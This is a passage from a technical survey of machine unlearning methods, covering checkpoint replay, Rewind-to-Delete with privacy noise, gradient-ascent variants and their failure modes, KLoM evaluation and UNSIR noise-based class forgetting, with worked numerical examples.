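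Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. A common form is

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t$$

with $\beta$ often set to 0.9. A forgotten gradient $g$ then moves the parameters by $\eta g$ in its own step (in the direction opposite to $g$), by $0.9\,\eta g$ in the next, by $0.81\,\eta g$ after that, and by $10\,\eta g$ in the long run. The logged update of its own batch contains only a tenth of this push, along with leftover pushes from earlier batches that the developer may want to keep. Subtraction would therefore be wrong even if the loss had no curvature at all.

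Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of the squared gradients and divides each parameter's step by the square root of that average. One unusually large gradient from an example that is later forgotten therefore makes the following steps smaller, including those for retained data. The logged updates do not record this effect separately.

Correcting the parameters leaves these running averages unchanged. Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that two models with the same parameters but different Adam averages may develop differently in further training. A developer who plans to continue training would also need to restore the optimiser's state.

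In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) measured the problem in simulations of online L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from a short memory of recent steps. Stewart applied various corrections and compared the resulting parameters and memory with those of a run that never received the deleted data. Correcting only the parameters reduced the combined error from 331 to 123 when the deleted data were recent, but increased it from 188 to 322 when they were chosen at random from the whole stream. Repeating the most recent part of training without the deleted data brought the error to zero or close to it, provided the repeated part went back far enough. Stewart studied convex problems, whose loss has no separate minima, so the size of these errors may not carry over to neural networks.

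### Going back to a checkpoint

A developer can avoid estimating the later effects by rerunning the later steps. In the one-parameter example, a developer who saved the model before training on the 10 could return to 1.00, train on the last 2 and arrive at exactly 1.50. Such a saved copy is called a checkpoint, and many developers already store checkpoints in case training crashes.

Abdullah X showed that repeating training from a checkpoint can remove data from a language model exactly. During training, the system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. After a deletion request, it loads a checkpoint from before the forgotten data was first used and repeats the rest of training, replacing each forgotten example with a dummy text that has zero weight. In a test on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia that deleted a random 5% of the examples, the parameters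 and optimiser state were bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run without those examples. The log takes 32 bytes per small batch, plus the list of examples, whereas amnesiac unlearning would have to log billions of numbers per update for a model this size.

The match is with a retraining run that keeps the original batch positions. When Abdullah X instead removed the examples and packed the rest into new batches, the parameters differed in all four tests on a smaller model.

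Exact replay can require repeating most of the training. If training passes through the data once and one random example must be removed, that example is used on average halfway through the run, so the developer repeats about half of the training. With nine random examples, the earliest is used on average a tenth of the way in, so the developer repeats about 90%. When training lasts many epochs, exact replay saves little because every example appears in the first epoch.

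*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) describes a method that rewinds training less far, to a checkpoint that already contains some influence of the forgotten data. The method is described for full-batch gradient descent, where each step uses the whole data set. The developer trains for $T$ steps and saves the parameters from $K$ steps before the end. After a deletion request, the developer loads this checkpoint and takes $K$ steps on the retain set alone. Both after the original training and after unlearning, the developer adds Gaussian noise to the parameters before using the model.

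Suppose the three values from the example form one full batch, and training lasts four steps from 0. The original model moves towards the average of 4.67 and ends at 4.375, while retraining on the two 2s ends at 1.875. Rewinding the original model by two steps returns it to 3.5, and two steps on the retained values then bring it to 2.375, which is 0.5 from the retrained model. Taking the same two steps from the final model instead would bring it to 2.594, which is 0.72 away. Rewinding gets closer here because it undoes the last two steps that included the 10 before training on the other values.

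If nobody saved a checkpoint, the developer can reconstruct one by solving for the parameters from which the last step must have started:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t+1} + \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

This calculation uses the gradient at the unknown earlier point $\theta_t$, whereas gradient ascent uses the gradient at the current point. In the first example, the last step on the value 2 ended at 3.75. Solving $w = 3.75 + 0.5(w-2)$ gives 5.5, the correct earlier value, but a step of gradient ascent from 3.75 gives 4.625. Mu and Klabjan show that the equation is solvable when the learning rate is small enough relative to the curvature. The calculation needs the full data set, including the forget set, but the developer can do it before any request arrives.

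### What the noise guarantees

The noise turns an approximate match into a formal guarantee. After rewinding, the unlearned parameters still differ from the retrained ones by some distance. If the developer can prove that this distance is at most $\Delta$, adding enough noise to both makes the two clouds of possible parameters overlap so much that an observer can hardly tell which one produced a given model. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition from differential privacy then holds if every parameter receives noise with standard deviation

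$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is 4.8 times $\Delta$ for each parameter. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the whole noise vector would be about 16,000 times as long as the gap it has to hide.

Mu and Klabjan proved a bound on the gap without assuming that the loss is convex, which is important because the losses of neural networks are not. They do assume that no example's gradient is ever longer than a constant $G$, and that a constant $L$ limits how fast each gradient can change as the parameters move. If $r$ is the share of the data to be forgotten,

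$$\Delta = \frac{2rG}{L}\left[\left(1+\frac{\eta L}{1-r}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta L)^K$$

The gap shrinks to zero as $K$ approaches $T$, when rewinding becomes full retraining, but it shrinks slowly at first. Mu and Klabjan estimated the constants for a network trained on hospital records for about 3,600 steps. With their estimates and 1% of the data to forget, rewinding half of the run lowers the bound by only 6%, and rewinding 90% lowers it by about half. After rewinding half of the run, the formula requires $\sigma \approx 475$ for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Mu and Klabjan used $\sigma = 0.01$ in their main comparisons.

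They acknowledge that the models remained useful only at very high values of $\varepsilon$, which they treat as a relative scale without its usual meaning. They also estimated $G$ from the gradients of batches and $L$ from small random changes to the finished network, but the proof needs bounds that hold for every example and all possible parameters. In their experiments, the guarantee therefore does not certify that little information remains, although the rewinding may still work well.

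### How well rewinding works

In one experiment, Mu and Klabjan trained a ResNet-18 to classify the gender of 100 celebrities from 32,000 photographs. They removed all the photographs of a few people, about 2% of the data. This is example forgetting because both genders remain in the data. They used batches of 512 because full-batch training was too slow. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

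| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9844 |
| Retrained | 0.9460 | 1.0000 | 0.9840 |
| Original, trained further on the retain set | 0.9975 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 |
| Rewound by 7% of the run | 0.9677 | 0.9903 | 0.9741 |
| Rewound by 74% | 0.9381 | 1.0000 | 0.9856 |
| Original with noise | 0.9742 | 0.9719 | 0.9591 |
| Rewound by 74%, with noise | 0.8998 | 0.9712 | 0.9534 |

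Without noise, rewinding by 74% came close to retraining on all three sets, while further training from the final model hardly changed the score on the forget set. But the improvement was uneven, and rewinding by 63% gave 0.8870 on the forget set, well below the retrained model. Compared with the retrained model, the noisy version in the last row drops too far on the forget set, and its test score is also lower, though Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop on the forget set as better unlearning.

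The methods were hard to tell apart on the hospital data. A network that predicted whether patients would stay longer than a week scored 0.7451 on the forget set before unlearning and 0.7447 after retraining, so leaving the network unchanged would have given almost the same score as retraining it. Unlearning time was roughly proportional to the distance rewound. On the photographs, the original training took 4.57 hours, rewinding by 19% took 0.91 hours and rewinding by 44% took 2.06 hours.

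*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) extended the guarantee to SGD with random batches. Two SGD runs can drift apart because they draw different batches, so the proof pairs the runs so that they draw the same batches wherever possible. This bounds the average distance between them, under the same kind of assumptions about gradients. For a nonconvex loss, the bound still grows exponentially with the length of training, but for a convex loss it grows only in proportion to the number of steps that the developer does not repeat.

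A bound on the average distance is weaker than a bound on the distance in every run. To allow for runs where the distance is above average, Mu and Klabjan divide by $\delta$ when they set the noise. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this multiplies the noise by 100,000, though they describe it as "a small cost to the dependence on $\delta$".

Mu and Klabjan also compared rewinding with descending, which means continuing to train the final model on the retain set. Descending has a guarantee when the loss is strongly convex, because the loss then has a single lowest point that both the unlearned and the retrained model approach. It can then need less noise than rewinding. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, and Mu and Klabjan prove no guarantee for descending in that case.

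In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan measured the distance to a retrained network directly, without noise. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the network away from the original and towards the retrained one, while descending moved it away from both. On the celebrity photographs, descending barely moved the network. Rewinding moved it away from the original, but its distance to the retrained network hardly changed, even though its score on the forget set fell. They suggest that this is because their theory guarantees a smaller distance only on average. Retraining with different random batches could also produce a network far from the one used for comparison, so the distance to that one network may be a poor measure of how much rewinding removed.

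## Gradient ascent when no log was kept

Amnesiac unlearning and rewinding both need something the developer saved during training. A developer who has only the finished network and the data can still compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set and move the parameters in the direction that increases the loss. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) used this method as a baseline, and later papers call it NegGrad, short for negative gradient. The method is fast because each step takes about as much computation as a training step and the forget set is usually small.

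### The update rule and its variants

NegGrad is the training rule with its sign reversed. Starting from the original model, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; F)$$

where $F$ is the forget set or a batch from it. The name "gradient ascent" can cause confusion, because some papers, including *The Unseen Threat* (2026), also use it for Amnesiac unlearning.

Golatkar and colleagues tried NegGrad on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of ten celebrities. When they used it to forget 100 images of one class, the network still classified all 100 correctly. Retrained networks misclassified 19.3% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images and 15.3% of the forgotten faces. When the forget set was a whole class, NegGrad raised its error to 100%, as retraining did, but the network could quickly relearn the class.

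Plain NegGrad does nothing to protect the retain set. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, therefore proposed NegGrad+, which lowers the loss on retained examples while raising it on forgotten ones. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\frac{\alpha}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} \ell_i \; - \; \frac{1-\alpha}{|F|} \sum_{i \in F} \ell_i$$

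where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $|R|$ and $|F|$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives each forgotten example nine times the weight of a retained one. They have equal weight at $\alpha = 0.9$, which is the retain set's share of the data. For a simplified two-layer network, Tang and Khanna prove that the training loss still converges if $\alpha$ is at least this large.

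Other variants alternate between the two sets. In SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues also introduced, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to match its outputs on the retain set but diverge from them on the forget set. Training for both goals at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates an epoch of ascent on the forget set with an epoch of descent on the retain set, then ends with extra epochs of descent to repair any damage.

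Adding descent makes the method more stable but does not guarantee that it forgets. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 images from one class with those of 50 from another, trained a ResNet on them, and then tried to unlearn the mislabelled images. The original model misclassified 56.0% of the test images in those two classes. NegGrad+ lowered this only to 47.5%, while retraining lowered it to 24.0% and SCRUB to 19.0%.

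### Why ascent is not training in reverse

Take again the model with one parameter that trained on the values 2, 10 and 2 and ended at 3.75, while the retrained model ended at 1.50. With a learning rate of 0.5, ascent on the 10 moves the parameter as follows:

| Ascent steps | Parameter | Distance from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −4.06 | 5.56 |
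| 3 | −11.09 | 12.59 |

A training step towards the 10 halves the parameter's distance from it, so undoing that step would double the distance. An ascent step multiplies the distance by only 1.5, because it uses the gradient at the current point. The first ascent step happens to bring the parameter closer to the retrained model than Amnesiac or single-gradient unlearning did. But each further step is longer than the last, so the parameter never converges.

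Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss equal to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient with respect to the network's score for that label has size $1-p$.

| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | nearly 1 |

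In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the network learns the right answer, so learning slows. Gradient ascent starts where the gradient is tiny and speeds up as the network gets worse. This slow start may be why NegGrad left all 100 images in the experiment by Golatkar and colleagues correctly classified. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) describes naive ascent as typically stagnating or oscillating, harming performance on the retained data while having little effect on the forget set.

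Once the probability of the correct answer is low, the network no longer gives that answer, but the gradient remains large and the loss has no maximum. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) points out that plain ascent therefore has no natural stopping point. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that both the weights and the gradients can grow without limit in a standard type of network. The damage can spread well beyond the forget set. In *UNO* (2025), 49 steps of ascent to remove the digit 1 made an image generator forget how to draw every digit. Adding descent on the retain set at the same learning rate did not prevent this.

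Ascent also ignores the curvature of the loss. At the end of training, the gradient over the whole data set is close to zero, so the gradients of the forget set and the retain set point in opposite directions and cancel out. The first ascent step on the forget set is therefore also a descent step on the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss trained to its minimum, the correct removal is

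$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta + B^{-1} \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

where $L_F$ is the summed loss on the forget set and $B$ is the Hessian of the summed loss on the retain set.

In the example, a model trained to its minimum on 2, 10 and 2 ends at their average, 4.67. The gradient for the 10 is −5.33 and $B$ is 2, so the formula gives 4.67 − 2.67 = 2.00, the average of the two retained values. An ascent step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives the same result. With many parameters, though, no single learning rate is right for every direction. If the retain loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the right learning rate for the flatter direction is 100 times too large for the more sharply curved one. Ascent can therefore overshoot in the sharply curved directions, where changes harm performance on the retain set the most.

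### Knowing when to stop

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so the developer has to choose one. Ideally, it would stop when the loss on each forgotten example equals the loss a retrained model would have on it. The developer doesn't know these target losses, which Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. The loss on some forgotten examples should hardly change, while the loss on some retained examples should rise because similar examples were forgotten.

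A single stopping time would not suit every example even if the developer knew the targets. Georgiev and colleagues ran SCRUB on CIFAR-10 and measured how closely its outputs on each image matched those of retrained models. The images reached their closest match at different times, and the outputs for many in the forget set then moved away from those of the retrained models while others were still getting closer.

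Kurmanji and colleagues estimate a common target from images that the network has never seen. They set aside validation images with the same mix of classes as the forget set, run SCRUB to the end and save a checkpoint after each epoch. They use the final model's error on the validation images as the target and go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to it. If the final model got 20% of the validation images wrong, and the error on the forget set after successive epochs was 2%, 9%, 18% and 45%, they would choose the third checkpoint.

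This rule changed the outcome in only one of the four CIFAR-10 cases in the main comparison, a ResNet that had to forget 100 images of one class. There it lowered the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack from 78.00% to 58.67%, compared with 54.00% for retraining and 50% for guessing. The rule depends on the final model still classifying unseen images about as well as a retrained model would. If ascent has damaged that ability, the target is too high.

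Georgiev and colleagues also tested the case where the developer does have the targets, by fine-tuning the original model to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This came close to full retraining with less than 5% of its computation, and examples that the model had unlearned generally stayed unlearned. The result suggests that much of the trouble with gradient ascent comes from what it optimises rather than from fine-tuning itself. In practice nobody has the retrained model's outputs, so the researchers replaced those outputs with predictions of how removing data changes a network. They fitted these predictions to between 1,000 and 40,000 networks trained on different subsets of the data, which takes so much computation that it makes sense only if the developer can spread it over many requests. A way of making the predictions with much less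 computation also worked, but less well.

### Comparing with 100 retrained models

Georgiev and colleagues introduced a test called KLoM (KL divergence of margins) to measure how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours an image's correct label over the others. Retraining gives a slightly different margin each time, so the test compares distributions of margins. For each image, the researchers collect the margins from 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones, then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If both were bell curves of equal width, a gap of one standard deviation between their centres would give a score of 0.5, and a gap of three would give 4.5.

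The researchers do this separately for the forget set, the retain set and unseen validation images. They report the 95th percentile in each set because the average can be good even when a group of images is handled badly. A method that makes the network guess at random fails this test, although it would pass a membership test that only compares forgotten images with unseen ones.

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) applied KLoM to ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three sets were random. For the other six, they used estimates of how strongly each training image influences the network's predictions on the others, and picked images that shared the strongest or second-strongest pattern of influence. For each set, they tried 35 combinations of settings for plain ascent and 48 for descent-ascent,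 which alternates ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, and ran every combination on 100 models.

Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. On a set of images with the strongest pattern of influence, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On random images, some ascent runs improved the score on the forget set but made the model much worse elsewhere. Some descent-ascent runs improved the forget score without breaking the model, but only on a set with the second-strongest pattern. These runs used about 25% as much computation as full retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

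Plain ascent also seemed to work in some runs on ten random images, but a developer could find those runs only by trying many learning rates and stopping times and comparing each result with retrained models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". To avoid it, they report every run instead of only the best one.

The choice of data set can also make a method appear to forget when it has barely changed the network. On MNIST, the original models were already so close to retrained ones that there was almost nothing to unlearn. With 10% of the data in the forget set, the original models' KLoM score was 1.79 on that set and 1.71 on validation images.

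### When forgotten and retained examples are alike

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute these failures to the similarity between the forget set and the retain set. The simplest case is a random forget set, on which a retrained model's accuracy should be close to its test accuracy. Their first lemma states how close:

$$P\left(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2 e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

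For 1,000 forgotten examples and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is $2e^{-5}$, or about 1.35%. The retrained CIFAR-10 network in the comparison by Li and colleagues fits this, with a gap of about three points. If ascent has lowered accuracy on a set of this size to 50% while test accuracy is still 90%, the network almost certainly differs from a retrained one. For 100 examples and the same five-point gap, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless for sets that small.

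Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can unlearn random examples by degrading performance on them without also harming the model. This conclusion goes further than the lemma, which describes only the retrained model. An original model often has 100% accuracy on the forget set because it has memorised some of those images. A small amount of ascent could in principle lower this accuracy to the test accuracy without reducing the test accuracy, but the lemma rules out lowering it much further.

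For forget sets that are not random, they analysed a version of logistic regression simple enough to solve exactly. The examples fall into groups, and each group affects only its own coordinate of the model. All examples in a group push its weight upwards, while a penalty of strength $\lambda$ holds it down. The weight at the end of training is $W(s/\lambda)$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)e^{W(z)} = z$. The value of $s$ depends on the procedure:

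$$s_{\text{original}} = \frac{|R_j|+|F_j|}{|R|+|F|}, \qquad s_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{|R_j|}{|R|}, \qquad s_{\text{descent-ascent}} = \frac{|R_j|}{|R|} - \frac{|F_j|}{|F|}$$

Here $|R_j|$ and $|F_j|$ are the numbers of retained and forgotten examples in group $j$. The first two values are the group's share of the training data. Descent-ascent subtracts the group's share of the forget set from its share of the retain set.

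Suppose there are 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, the group has 90 of the retained ones, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The table shows the weight for different numbers of forgotten examples in the group.

| Forgotten examples in the group | Original | Retrained | Descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.567 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.567 | 0.352 |
| 10 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.602 | 0.567 | falls without limit |

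With five forgotten examples, the group makes up 9.5% of the original data and 10% of the retain set, so its weight should rise slightly, from 0.549 to 0.567. Descent-ascent instead subtracts 5% from 10% and lowers the weight to 0.352. Stopping early would not help, because even the first step lowers the weight. Weighting every example equally, as Tang and Khanna suggest, would reduce the error, but the weight would still fall, to 0.510.

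The row with ten forgotten examples is what a random forget set would give on average. The original and retrained weights are equal there, so the weight should not change, but descent-ascent removes everything the model learned from the group. With 20 forgotten examples, the group is over-represented in the forget set and the weight should fall. Ascent starts in the right direction, but it passes the retrained value and never stops. Class forgetting is the extreme case, because no retained example is left in the group. This may help explain why NegGrad did better on whole classes.

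This model leaves out memorisation. All examples in a group have the same effect, so the model cannot learn anything about one of them that it would not also learn from the others. A neural network can memorise details of a single example, and example forgetting should remove those details. The formula describes how ascent damages what the forgotten and retained examples have in common, but not how well ascent removes the memorised details.

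Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. In another small example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used four identical training points and tried to remove the influence of two of them. Ascent on those two exactly cancelled descent on the other two, so the model trained as if all four had been removed. It reached a boundary that classified 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, whereas retraining got 11 right. This boundary was a local minimum of the loss, so ordinary fine-tuning could not move the model away from it. Because they chose the points to produce this failure, the example does not show how often it happens.

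### When one ascent step is enough

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single ascent step can succeed. They consider classifiers with two classes and no penalty on the weights. With enough training, such a classifier approaches one that separates the classes by a wide margin. If the classifier is linear, its weights are then a sum over the training examples:

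$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the classifier relies on the example. An ascent step on example $x_l$ moves the weights along $-y_l x_l$. A step of the right size therefore subtracts exactly $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

The amount of overlap between the examples determines whether the rest is what retraining would have produced. Suppose the retained examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and all labels are +1. The table gives the weights for two different forgotten examples.

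| Forgotten example | Original weights | After one ascent step | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.625, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

In the first row, the forgotten example is at right angles to the retained ones, and the ascent step gives the same classifier as retraining. In the second row, the forgotten example overlaps with the retained example (1, 0, 0). Learning from the forgotten example helped the original classifier classify that retained example, so it relied less on the retained example itself. The ascent step removes this help but doesn't increase the classifier's reliance on the retained example, as retraining would.

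Melamed and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that the examples have nearly equal length and are nearly orthogonal. The assumption is very strict. For a linear classifier with 1,000 training examples, no two may have an inner product larger than 0.000025. Two random vectors of length one typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so they would need more than 1.6 billion dimensions to meet this limit. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 dimensions, and photographs of the same class resemble each other far more than random vectors do.

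The step must also be the right size, which depends on $\lambda_l$. This size can be much larger than an ordinary learning rate because the gradient on a well-learned example is tiny. In a test with ten training points in 1,000 dimensions, steps that were much too short or too long gave clearly worse results. The theorem also covers forgetting several examples at once, but each one needs its own step size. The missing targets problem therefore remains, except that the unknown target for each example is now a step size instead of a loss.

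The guarantee is strongest for linear classifiers, where only one solution has the widest margin and the unlearned weights point in almost the same direction as the retrained ones. A two-layer ReLU network can have many solutions that satisfy the conditions for a wide margin. Melamed and colleagues prove that gradient ascent ends close to a solution that approximately satisfies these conditions for the retain set. They describe this as a necessary condition for successful unlearning, but retraining might have reached a different solution.

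The two theories agree on cases that satisfy both sets of assumptions. When a group in the logistic regression has one forgotten example and no retained ones, the original weight is about 0.01 and the retrained weight is zero. Ascent then moves the weight toward zero, and one step of the right length reaches it. Melamed and colleagues study this situation. When the group also contains retained examples, ascent removes what the model learned from them too, which is the situation Mavrothalassitis and colleagues study. The theories also differ in how long ascent lasts, since one concerns a single measured step and the other concerns where descent-ascent ends if it continues.

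Neither proof covers deep networks. The CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with overlap causing the damage, because ascent failed most clearly on images that shared a strong pattern of influence. But those images also affected the network more than random ones did, so the experiments do not separate the effect of overlap from that of stronger influence. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues leave open which kinds of similarity are the most harmful. They suggest estimating how strongly the forget set and the retain set influence each other before using ascent, but note that this creates its own privacy problem, since the developer would have to examine everyone else's data to delete one person's safely.

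## Overwriting a class with noise: UNSIR

Gradient ascent needs the forget set, which the developer may already have deleted. Tarun, Chundawat, Mandal and Kankanhalli designed UNSIR for this situation in 2021 and revised their paper in 2023. The developer makes synthetic noise to replace the missing images, then trains the network to label this noise as the forgotten class.

### Unlearning without the forget images

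Tarun and colleagues give the example of a company that has to remove a person from a face-recognition network but no longer has that person's photographs. They assume that people can demand immediate deletion of their data, while the company gets a limited time to remove what the network learned from it. During that time, the company can use only everyone else's data. They call this setting zero-glance because the unlearning procedure never sees the forget set.

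Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* that developers should always delete data before unlearning it, because unlearning first may leave cached or duplicate copies behind, which they think could violate the GDPR. Both amnesiac unlearning and UNSIR can work without the forget images. Amnesiac unlearning needs its log of updates, whereas UNSIR needs only the original model, the label of the forgotten class and a sample of retained images. *Jellyfish* (2026) describes an extension, EMMN, that replaces the retained images with noise as well.

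The zero-glance setting makes the result harder to check, because a developer who has deleted the images cannot measure accuracy on them. Tarun and colleagues kept the forget images for testing, so they could see which learning rates worked. A company that had deleted them would have to choose its settings some other way, for example by trying them on a class it still has, and could not confirm that they worked on the deleted one.

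### Making the noise

The developer first freezes the original model, so that its parameters cannot change. The noise starts as random numbers from a normal distribution, in an array the size of an input image. The developer assigns it the label of the forgotten class, $y_F$, and then adjusts the numbers to raise the model's loss on that label. With slightly different symbols, the problem is

$$\min_N \; \left[ -L(\theta; N, y_F) + \lambda \lVert N \rVert \right]$$

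where $N$ is the noise, $\theta$ the frozen parameters and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large values. This is gradient ascent on the input instead of the parameters. It produces error-maximising noise, an input that the original model is confident does not belong to the forgotten class. The developer needs no images of the class for this, because the model and the label are enough to compute the gradient.

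The penalty keeps the numbers in the noise from growing too large. Without it, Tarun and colleagues warn, the network might simply learn that inputs with large values belong to the forgotten class. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in their main experiments, but its value seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class was zero for every value they tried from 0 to 10. The retain accuracy of a ResNet-18 was 71.06% with the penalty and 67.03% without it. But another test gave 67.05% with the penalty and apparently the same settings, so the difference may be due to chance. For AllCNN, a small convolutional network, the penalty made almost no difference.

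The best value of $\lambda$ may still vary between classes. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (2024) applied UNSIR to a text classifier that predicts ratings from 1 to 5, using a $\lambda$ of 0.1 for the three lowest ratings and 0 for the other two.

### Impair and repair

Next, the developer mixes copies of the noise with the sample of retained images and trains the network on this mixture for one epoch at a high learning rate. The noise has the forgotten class's label, and the retained images keep their correct labels. Tarun and colleagues call this training the impair step. In the repair step, the developer trains the network for one more epoch on the retained images alone, usually at a lower learning rate.

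For CIFAR-10, UNSIR optimised one batch of 256 noise inputs and used 20 copies of it, or 5,120 inputs in total. It mixed these with 1,000 images from each retained class, a fifth of those available. When the network has to forget one class, the mixture contains 9,000 retained images, so about 36% of the inputs carry the forgotten label, compared with about 7% for each retained label. The learning rate was 0.02 for the impair step and 0.01 for the repair step.

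With batches of 256, the impair step takes 56 parameter updates and the repair step takes 36. The procedure took less than four seconds, including generating the noise, compared with about ten minutes for retraining. To forget several classes, the developer generates noise for each class but runs the impair and repair steps only once.

### How training on noise affects real images

UNSIR's impair step is ordinary gradient descent on inputs with misleading labels. UNSIR does not reverse any earlier update, and none of its steps acts directly on real forget images. The impair step can still affect those images because the network uses the same weights for them and for the noise. Training the network to give the noise the forgotten label changes weights that it previously used to recognise the class.

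The high loss makes these changes large. A classifier gives each label $k$ a score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to one. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to each score is the probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

The target $t_k$ is 1 for the label in the training data and 0 for all others. If the network gives a noise input a probability of 0.01 for the forgotten label, the gradient for that label's score is −0.99. For a real image with a probability of 0.81, it is −0.19, so the noise input pushes the score up about five times as hard. The effect on the weights also depends on which neurons each input activates, but Tarun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that examples with a high loss influence the parameters more.

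The same formula shows why the impair step can damage the retained classes. Suppose the network gives a noise input a probability of 0.01 for "aeroplane" and 0.90 for "ship". Training the network to call this input an aeroplane raises the aeroplane score, but the gradient for the ship score is +0.90, so the same step lowers that score. The retained images in the mixture counteract this by training the network to keep recognising real ships.

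A small example shows how noise can change the classification of an image that the network never sees during unlearning. Suppose a classifier only decides whether an input belongs to the forgotten class. It multiplies the input's two features by the weights 2 and −2 and adds the results to get a score. A sigmoid function, the two-class version of softmax, turns this score into a probability. A forget image has the features (1, 0), so its score is 2. A retained image has the features (0, 1), so its score is −2.

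Raising the loss moves the noise in the direction opposite to the weights. Suppose it ends at (−1, 1), where the score is −4. The developer then trains on the noise, with the forgotten label, and on the retained image, with its correct label. With a learning rate of 1, and the two gradients added together at each step, the classifier gives these probabilities for the forgotten class:

| Stage | Forget image | Retained image | Noise |
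|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| After four impair steps | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After two repair steps | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The classifier stops recognising the forget image, although that image was not in the training data for either step. The noise has −1 where the forget image has 1, so raising the score of the noise lowers the first weight from 2 to about −0.95. The impair step also makes the classifier less certain about the retained image. The repair step partly reverses this, and it leaves the first weight unchanged because the retained image has a zero in that position.

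A high loss alone would not have been enough. Noise at (0, 2) also has a score of −4 and therefore the same loss, but because its first feature is zero, training on it would leave the first weight at 2 and the forget image's probability at 0.88. In this simple classifier, optimising the noise finds the useful direction. In a deep network, however, an input can also have a high loss just because it strongly resembles a retained class. UNSIR's objective does not require the noise to oppose the features by which the network recognises the forgotten class.

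Unlike gradient ascent on the parameters, the impair step has a natural end, because the loss cannot fall below zero and the gradients from the noise shrink as the network learns to give it the forgotten label. A learning rate that is too high can still ruin the network.

### Accuracy on objects and faces

Tarun and colleagues tested UNSIR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and VGGFace-100, a set of photographs of 100 people in which each person is a class. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch for 40 epochs. For the other two data sets, they used networks already trained on a large general collection of images. The table shows some of the results. ViT stands for Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

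| Data and network | Classes forgotten | Forget set: original | Forget set: UNSIR | Retain set: original | Retain set: retrained | Retain set: UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 81.01% | 0% | 77.86% | 78.32% | 71.06% |
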